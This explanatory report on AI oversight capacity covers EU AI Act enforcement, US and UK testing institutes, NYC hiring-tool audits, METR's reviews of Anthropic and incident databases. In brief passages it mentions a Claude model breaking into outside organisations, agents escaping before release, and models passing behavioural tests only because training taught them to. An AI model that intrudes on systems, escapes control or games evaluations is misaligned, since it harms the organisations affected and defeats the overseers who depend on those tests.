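On 27 September 2026, the New York Times published an investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, based on more than 20 interviews. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), they found that AI had made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever. They described the AI Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale. They reported that worries about competitiveness had slowed its implementation, that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the safety unit had about 40 people.

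Uuk reports that in the following weeks Virkkunen publicly called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the summer's incidents and promised to keep enforcing it. In October she said, "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules." Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Enforcement has begun, as Virkkunen says, but the critics are right that the office is small and that its mandate may not cover some testing. The claim that the gap is among the widest ever is harder to assess, because interviews can show that officials feel overtaken but not how the gap compares with those for earlier technologies.

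### Most of the Act depends on national authorities

National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most employers that use AI for hiring and most banks that use it for credit scoring. The AI Office covers general-purpose models, AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The EU's data protection supervisor covers AI used by EU institutions.

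Each EU member state had to name its authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. In April, Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) surveyed 19 countries and found national AI laws in force only in Denmark, Finland and Italy. Another nine EU countries had proposed such laws.

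The position looked much better by September. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 72 bodies with AI Act duties in the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined structure, so 26 of the 27 EU states had one. About two-thirds of the 30 countries divide the work among existing regulators, and eight, including Spain and Germany, concentrate it in one main body.

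Some of the apparent rise from eight to 26 states ready to enforce the Act in six months comes from a difference in method. Marcelin counted entries on a Commission list, whereas Cabas Arráiz looked mainly at national laws and decrees and included authorities that were not yet in the Commission's registers. The September figure of 26 is the better guide to whether governments have chosen their enforcement authorities, but it is not an updated count of official contact points.

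The number of bodies is also a poor measure of their capacity. Cabas Arráiz lists 41 market surveillance authorities, which check systems already on the market, and 28 notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify products. Some bodies have more than one role. A telecoms regulator that gains AI duties but no new staff would still count as one of the 72. In August, the Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on governments giving these authorities adequate resources.

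### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, move 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, gives the same years in its summary of the Commission's August announcement.

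Supporters can describe the delay as time to prepare. Companies need technical standards that explain how to comply, and some need outside bodies to assess their products. Christoph notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal made the delay conditional on whether these were ready. The Commission's list had only eight contact points in March 2026, so many national authorities were probably not ready either. Enforcing the rules on time might have led to uneven treatment across countries and left companies guessing what the law required.

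The other reading is that Europe retreated under pressure. The New York Times investigation attributes the slow implementation to fears about competitiveness, and Soares describes growing criticism of EU digital rules from the Trump administration. Governments were also partly responsible for not being ready, since the speed of AI did not prevent them from naming an authority by August 2025.

Both readings are partly true, and events in 2027 should help show which is more accurate. If standards appear and national authorities hire inspectors, the delay will have allowed useful preparation. A second postponement with few new inspectors would be strong evidence of retreat.

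The delay temporarily removes legal duties but leaves the risks unchanged. In 2026, an employer can still use a hiring tool that may reject applicants unfairly, so the demand for oversight stays the same. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but applicants and regulators will have to rely on those laws without the documentation and human oversight that the high-risk rules will require.

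### The United States tests models without the power to demand them

The US government created CAISI's predecessor in 2023. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but no company or federal agency has to follow its advice.

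The US government does have power over AI models. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISSI appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISSI's findings had little influence and that the president's advisers competed to shape the decision. The government has no reliable process for using its expertise to inform how it uses its legal power.

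Two reported figures for CAISSI's budget differ because one includes loan money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, with AISI receiving almost six times as much. The higher figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, because the loan is spread over two years. Both comparisons put AISI's annual budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

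CAISSI has become harder to judge from outside. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a web page on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's sources said that testing continued, so the deletion does not mean the agreements ended.

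In June the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let publication resume. He argued that outside researchers build on the findings and that businesses had learned from CAISI about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The Associated Press reported in November that publication was still suspended and that the White House had not answered its specific questions about CAISI.

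Government testing may still have grown without the public seeing it. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If they have, the government may know more about these models than before, even though the public knows less. Secrecy can be reasonable for a test that reveals how to attack a bank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials acted on a bad result.

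Some of CAISSI's work still reaches the public. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a test Scale AI released to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. A new test adds capacity, but it is not a published assessment of any particular model.

CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could then alter or mute safety findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more influence and money.

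### Proposals to strengthen CAISSI

Several proposals would give CAISSI more money, though only some would give it more authority. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISSI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISSI into law and authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in June. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, a separate budget law must provide the money.

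A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISSI license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The think tank IFP estimated the cost of each task that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave to CAISI. It put the total at $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for a version able to do everything. IFP assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so most of the money would go on people rather than computing power. It also suggested ways to fund CAISI without waiting for Congress, such as moving money from elsewhere in CAISI's parent agency.

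### State enforcers and existing federal law

State attorneys general have enforcement powers that CAISI lacks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The Texas attorney general enforces an AI law that took effect in January 2026. State officials can also use older consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws against companies that use AI.

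A fair estimate of US capacity should include this work, which is hard to count. A state lawyer may handle an AI case one month and a case about used cars the next, so a list of AI specialists would miss her. The best evidence is the number of AI investigations and cases, followed by the hours staff spent on them. Future federal law could reduce this capacity. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state laws, and Transformer says it lost the support of most Democrats as a result.

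Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing law already covers many of AI's harms. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that the US has relied for decades on laws written for other industries. They compare the result to software in which each hasty fix makes the next one harder, and want Congress to create a new expert agency. Older law can deal with familiar harms such as fraud, but it helps much less when an official wants to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

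### Britain separates expertise from legal power

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It also has more visible results than CAISSI. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISSI had found. This is only rough evidence of skill, because companies choose what to publish and CAISSI's findings may be secret.

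But AISI has no direct regulatory powers. It can tell a developer about a dangerous flaw but cannot order the developer to fix it or delay a release. It relies on companies' cooperation and on its links with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

The UK's legal powers over AI belong mostly to existing regulators for fields such as finance, medicines and personal data. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2024 it ordered the leisure centre operator Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to record staff attendance. The regulator acted under a general privacy law, but the order is still oversight of AI in use.

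AISI may understand a model well but has no say over how an employer uses it, while a sector regulator has that say but may not understand the model. British capacity to supervise AI therefore depends on how often AISI's findings reach a regulator with the power to act, which a staff count for either body would not measure.

### China checks chatbots before release

AFP's *US, China, EU* (2026) describes the three as taking different approaches to governing AI. China relies much more than the other two on checks before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if those services can influence public opinion. The national internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

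China would therefore do well on the questions about mandate, powers and information. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of protection from harm. The rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so some of the checking enforces political censorship. The total also does not show how often officials inspect a service after it passes the initial check.

### A worked example: capacity against estimated need

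A staff count or budget is more useful when compared with an estimate of what the work requires. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. IFP's $84 million is a similar estimate for the US.

| | Available | Estimated need | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, two enforcement teams, July 2026 | 72 staff | 160 staff | 45% |
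| The same teams with all 38 proposed posts | 110 staff | 160 staff | 69% |
| CAISSI, 2026 | $15m | $84m | 18% |
| CAISSI, 2027 budget request | $27m | $84m | 32% |

These shares depend as much on the estimate of staff needed as on the staff count. The AI Office has 45% of the staff in Pour Demain's estimate but 36% of Voss's target of 200. If only the 38 people in its safety team supervise general-purpose models, its share of Pour Demain's figure is 24%. CAISI's share rises from 18% to 58% when measured against IFP's minimal version. All three estimates come from people who were arguing for more resources, so the true need could be lower. It could also be higher, since IFP made its estimate before the summer's incidents.

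These percentages measure staff and money, which are only two parts of oversight capacity. CAISSI could receive all $84 million and still need a company's permission to test its model. The AI Office could reach 160 staff and still lack authority over an agent that escapes before release. The table also omits the national authorities that will supervise most high-risk uses in Europe. The useful figure for them is the number of inspectors working on AI, because an authority can exist without having anyone available to visit an employer.

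## Counting independent audits and auditors

A government with too few inspectors can require companies to hire outside auditors instead. New York City has done this since July 2023 for some of the software that employers use to choose staff. Its Local Law 144 is the best starting point for counting AI audits, because researchers have looked for the audits that employers published and state officials have checked how well the city enforces the law.

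### How an audit works

An audit of a hiring tool has six steps:

1. Scope: the auditor and the client decide which tool, jobs and groups of applicants to cover.
2. Criteria: they choose the standard that the tool has to meet.
3. Access: the auditor obtains records of past decisions, and sometimes the software itself.
4. Testing: the auditor compares, for example, how often the tool advances men and women.
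5. Finding: the auditor reports whether the tool met the criteria.
6. Follow-up: the client fixes any problems, and somebody checks the repair.

Most counts of audits tally published findings. An audit with no access to the software and no follow-up counts as much as one with both.

Local Law 144 prescribes the main statistic but leaves much of the rest open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach different results.

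### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor examines

A company's own staff carry out internal audits and can see more than any outsider. But the public does not regard their work as independent, and companies rarely share the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

In a client-paid audit, the kind Local Law 144 requires, the company hires an outside firm. The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for harsh findings may lose business. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large online platforms to pay for audits of their own compliance.

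A fully independent auditor takes no money from the company it audits and doesn't need its invitation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Such auditors usually have to work from public records, because the company has no reason to give them access.

Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a management system looks at procedures, such as who approves a new AI tool and who handles complaints about it. An audit of a model tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. An audit of effects looks at how the AI's use affected people. A bank could have excellent procedures and still use a credit-scoring model that turns down reliable borrowers, so certifying its procedures should not count as checking its lending.

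### What 391 employers published

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it audited every year for race and sex bias, post the results and notify applicants. Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for these documents as a job seeker would, for the paper *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3%) had posted notices.

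Many of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because they may have had nothing to publish. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human decisions. Two employers could buy the same program, and one could lawfully skip the audit by giving the score a little less weight.

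Other employers may have used no such tool, or posted the report where the students did not find it. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, which would be a breach. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 published reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did.

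Employers also have a reason not to look for bias. A discrimination case that starts from a published audit could cost them far more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum in fines at $547,500 a year.

### How many audits are there?

The number of published audits is uncertain because the city keeps no public register. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 25 reports for 2023. They spent hundreds of hours searching websites. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so anyone tracking the trend has to save dated copies.

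By early November 2024, the same team had found 116 audits, but that total shrinks with a different unit of count.

| Unit of count | Number |
|---|---|
| Audits of one tool for one position | 116 |
| Audit reports | 44 |
| Organisations that posted a report | 31 |
| Vendors of the tools | 22 |
| Auditing firms | 11 |

The first figure is almost four times the third. The number of employers that have had their hiring tools checked is much closer to 31 than to 116, but 31 is still too high because it includes some vendors.

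Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue also posted reports with identical results. The law allows auditors to pool data from different employers, so these reports may all rest on one analysis. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

Few auditors do this work, and three firms produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting (20%) and BABL AI (16%). Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by new ones in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers without a new report may have stopped using the tool or posted their report after the search ended.

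### What the audits measured

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

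Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Missing data on a few applicants can change the result. Suppose ten more women apply without stating their sex, and the tool rejects them all. Counting them lowers the women's selection rate to 40/110 and their impact ratio to 0.73. If the tool had advanced all ten, the ratio would have risen to 0.91.

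Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

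The required statistic can also fail to reflect how an employer uses a tool. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all of them could be men.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of past applicants, 16% used test data and 9% did not make the source clear. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The result shows nothing about the tool's effect on anyone, but the audit still counts toward the total.

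Summaries of the results can appear to conflict because some give the share of ratios and others the share of audits, and each audit contains many ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, whereas 53% of the 116 audits in the later study had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier sample had about 30 ratios per report, and if each had a 4% chance of being low, about 70% of reports would include a low one.

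### One problem or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

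The most useful figures come from a repeat inspection described in the software vendor's blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. If all 17 were real and included the one the department had found, the department caught about 6% of them.

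A second inspection like this measures how much the first one missed, which a count of inspections can't show. The 6% may not hold for every employer in the city, because the 32 employers may not be typical and some of the 17 cases might be lawful.

The department received only two complaints in the period. This is weak evidence of compliance because applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, as the Comptroller's office noted in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Auditors also made 12 test calls to report a problem, and the city routed only three correctly.

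The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper expects that employers may face stricter enforcement, and the vendor's blog describes 2026 as a year of more investigations and real penalties. All three firms sell services to employers, so they benefit if employers expect a crackdown. Published fines, or another check of the same 32 companies, would be better evidence of stricter enforcement.

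The city's response to earlier recommendations gives some reason for doubt. In 2023, the Comptroller advised the city on how its own agencies should manage AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city had carried out only part of that advice by April 2026.

### Certificates for managing AI

Many companies hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for AI and how the organisation assesses risks and corrects mistakes. A certifier examines the organisation's procedures, issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a shorter check. The organisation chooses and pays the certifier.

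Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so nobody could have learned from it whether a Claude model might break into outside organisations, as one did in summer 2026.

A total count of certificates is useful only once they are sorted by certifier, scope and company. Only some come from accredited certifiers, whose competence a national body such as UKAS in Britain has checked. ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard for firms that certify AI management, has existed only since July 2025. A certificate may also cover only one product or office, which its scope statement identifies. Different parts of one company may hold separate certificates, so the number of certificates can exceed the number of companies audited.

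The number of qualified auditors is a better guide to capacity than the number of certificates. Suppose a certifier has 20 auditors who each spend 150 days a year on audits, or 3,000 days in all. If a first certification takes 15 days, the certifier can take on 200 new clients in its first year. If each yearly check takes five days, those 200 clients use up 1,000 days of the second year, which leaves time for only 133 new ones. The number of certificates would keep rising while the certifier's capacity for new clients fell.

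### Who will assess high-risk systems in Europe?

The EU's AI Act gives some of the assessment of high-risk systems to notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has approved to assess products before sale. Cabas Arráiz counted 28 notifying authorities, but these only approve notified bodies, so the figure doesn't indicate how many assessors exist. The European Commission lists notified bodies in its NANDO database. The relevant count is of those designated under the AI Act, because an organisation listed for toys or lifts may have no authority to assess AI.

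Most high-risk systems will not need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of systems for hiring, credit scoring and education can assess their own compliance, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating high-risk systems in general, including hiring tools. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for AI in products that already need it under other laws, such as many medical devices. Europe could therefore have plenty of notified bodies and still have no independent check on a hiring tool before employers use it.

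Assessors also need technical standards that turn broad legal duties into requirements they can test. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025.

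Delays in setting standards increase demand for assessors and make their job harder. A provider of a biometric system can choose to assess its own system if it applies harmonised standards, but it must use an outside assessor if none exist.

### What outside reviewers see at leading AI developers

Much of the evidence an auditor would want from a leading AI developer concerns unreleased models and secret training methods. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, does a large part of the existing outside review. Its publications list includes eight reviews of particular companies' models, safeguards or risk reports between March and early November 2026. Six concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI, so the total is a better measure of access to those two companies than of oversight across the industry.

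A wider pilot in February and March 2026 also included Google and Meta. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the report, but any could withdraw silently before approving the release of its own information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether other companies took part and withdrew.

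METR depends on companies to invite its reviews, and it says that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it contested. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

The deepest review so far is METR's November 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study involved about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and around 15 interviews. METR examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

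*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, however, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

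Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, while other choices of method gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The team also relied on evidence that the public cannot see, so readers could only partly check the conclusion. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

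The access still revealed a difference between public and private statements that no outsider could have discovered. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

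METR has also criticised its host, Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the small sample and framing of a survey it relied on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR cannot make the company act on such findings.

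Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to progress faster. Faster progress elsewhere could add to the risk METR was studying, so this is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors. It is a weaker reason to let only one reviewer see them, because a second team with the same access could test METR's judgement without publishing anything secret.

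Access has widened since the pilot. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR meets a strict test of financial independence, but it can do this work only while companies give it access.

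### Auditing before there are agreed criteria

Some researchers want these reviews to become regular audits. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to argue that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI has $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI campaigns for audits, so its launch does not itself increase the number of auditors.

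The institute's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to private information. They would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

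The proposal has four assurance levels, from an audit with a fixed end date to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were probably nearer the bottom of this scale than the top, since they had an end date and Anthropic controlled what METR could see. Reporting each audit's level would at least keep a brief review from counting the same as permanent access.

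The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that such work can be called auditing yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a behavioural test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. In her view, outside experts need to see and debate the evidence first, because standards cannot develop from judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

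Her objection is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI, where passing an audit would show little more than that a particular reviewer was satisfied. It has less force for a company's security and record-keeping, because an auditor can already test whether an intruder could copy a model, or whether the public version of a risk report matches the private one.

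## Reading incident reports

An AI-related harm appears in a public count only after it has passed through six stages, and it can drop out at any of them:

1. The harm happens.
2. Somebody notices it. A tenant who pays too much because local landlords use the same pricing program may think that rents have simply gone up.
3. Somebody traces it to AI. A family that loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that software produced it.
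4. Somebody reports it to the company, an authority or a journalist.
5. Somebody investigates what went wrong.
6. Somebody publishes an account of it.

The order can vary, since a newspaper may publish a story before anyone investigates.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in a year. People notice half of them (500), trace 40% of those to AI (200) and report a quarter of the traced harms (50). Authorities investigate 40% of the reports (20) and publish half of their findings (10). If people learned to trace 80% of the harms they notice to AI, the number of published findings would double to 20, with no change in harm.

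### How the two main counts are made

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include it. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. Checking cases by hand produces better records, but it is slow. Coverage also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

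The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news in many languages. Its software sorts events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. Stanford HAI counted only the incidents and found a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The January count exceeded the other database's total for all of 2025.

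The difference comes from the method as well as the number of articles scanned. On 5 December 2026, 11 of the 17 newest classified entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* were hazards. They included warnings about AI from Bill Gates and the head of MI6, and two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price. One of the six incidents was a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost any money, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm.

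Oversight can also add to the incident count. The monitor has a December entry for the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over events from months earlier.

Neither count reflects how much harm an incident caused. In the AI Incident Database, a Taiwanese scam ring accused of defrauding more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software counts as one incident. So does a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

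Some kinds of harm are also much easier to find than others. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and its editor groups them by theme in Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*. Of these, 27 involve scams and impersonation and 25 involve political manipulation. Only five concern jobs, prices and other economic harms, and one of those is about scoring job applicants. Scam victims usually find out that they have lost money, and fake political videos circulate in public, but rejected applicants rarely see how a program scored them. Finding only one such case is therefore very weak evidence that hiring tools are safe.

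### Bringing the counts up to date

The AI Incident Database gives each new incident a number, so the range of numbers assigned in a given period shows how fast the database is growing. Atherton gives the ranges for August to October 2025 and for the following three months.

| Period | Incidents added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
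| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The monthly rate of added incidents rose by 78% from the first period to the last, but this measures the editors' output rather than the number of harms. Atherton warns against using clusters in the data to measure how often harms occur. For example, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton found them after fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news and work backwards through earlier cases.

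Many entries are also old. At least 47 of the 148 incidents happened before 2026. In one, police arrested a woman in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly relying on a false lead from facial recognition. The incident was added to the database about five years later.

These late entries change the annual totals, because Stanford's chart counts incidents in the year they happened. At least 37 of the incidents added between May and July date from 2025, which would raise that year's total of 362 by about 10%. A total taken soon after a year ends will usually be too low, and a partial total for 2026 would have the same problem.

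The OECD's running total is harder to use because it counts hazards as well as incidents. It rose from about 18,935, when the latest entry listed was dated 10 November, to 19,660 on 5 December. That is an increase of 725 in 25 days, or about 870 a month, but it doesn't show that incidents have doubled since January's peak of 435. Only six of the 17 newest entries were incidents. At that proportion, there would be about 300 incidents a month, close to Stanford's earlier average. Seventeen entries are too few for a firm estimate, but hazards could account for much of the apparent increase.

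The OECD monitor's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the latest entry was dated 14 September, but 17,048 when the latest entry was dated 16 September. The OECD may have merged duplicates or reclassified some events. Anyone using the monitor to follow a trend should download all the months on the same day, with the same filters.

### A worked example: incidents per user

The AI Incident Database's annual total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of US adults who used generative AI rose by about 22%, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.6% a year later. Recorded incidents per user therefore rose by about 27% (1.55/1.22 = 1.27).

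This comparison is rough because the database covers the whole world and the survey covers one country. The database also includes incidents involving facial recognition and self-driving cars, which can harm people who have never used a chatbot.

The result depends heavily on the choice of data. AI-assisted work hours grew by about 33% a year, and dividing incidents by hours instead of users gives an increase of 17%. Including late entries raises the increase per user to 38%. The batch from May to July 2026 contains at least 37 incidents from 2025 and four from 2024, which bring the totals to 399 for 2025 and 237 for 2024.

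Even a perfectly measured increase would not show that AI had become more harmful, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = users × harms per user × share of harms recorded

The survey measures the first quantity, but nobody knows the other two. Suppose the database recorded 10% of all harms in 2024, so its 233 incidents represented 2,330 harms. Three very different scenarios for 2025 would each result in 362 recorded incidents.

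| | Actual harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,330 | 10% | 233 |
| 2025, if harms per user rose 27% | 3,620 | 10% | 362 |
| 2025, if harms per user did not change | 2,840 | 12.7% | 362 |
| 2025, if harms per user fell 20% | 2,270 | 15.9% | 362 |

The share of incidents that are recorded could rise because journalists write more about AI, victims learn to recognise its role or editors search more thoroughly. The OECD says that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This fits the idea that growing press interest explains much of the rise in recorded incidents, but it does not prove it, because a surge in stories about new products would reduce incidents' share of AI news even if harm were increasing.

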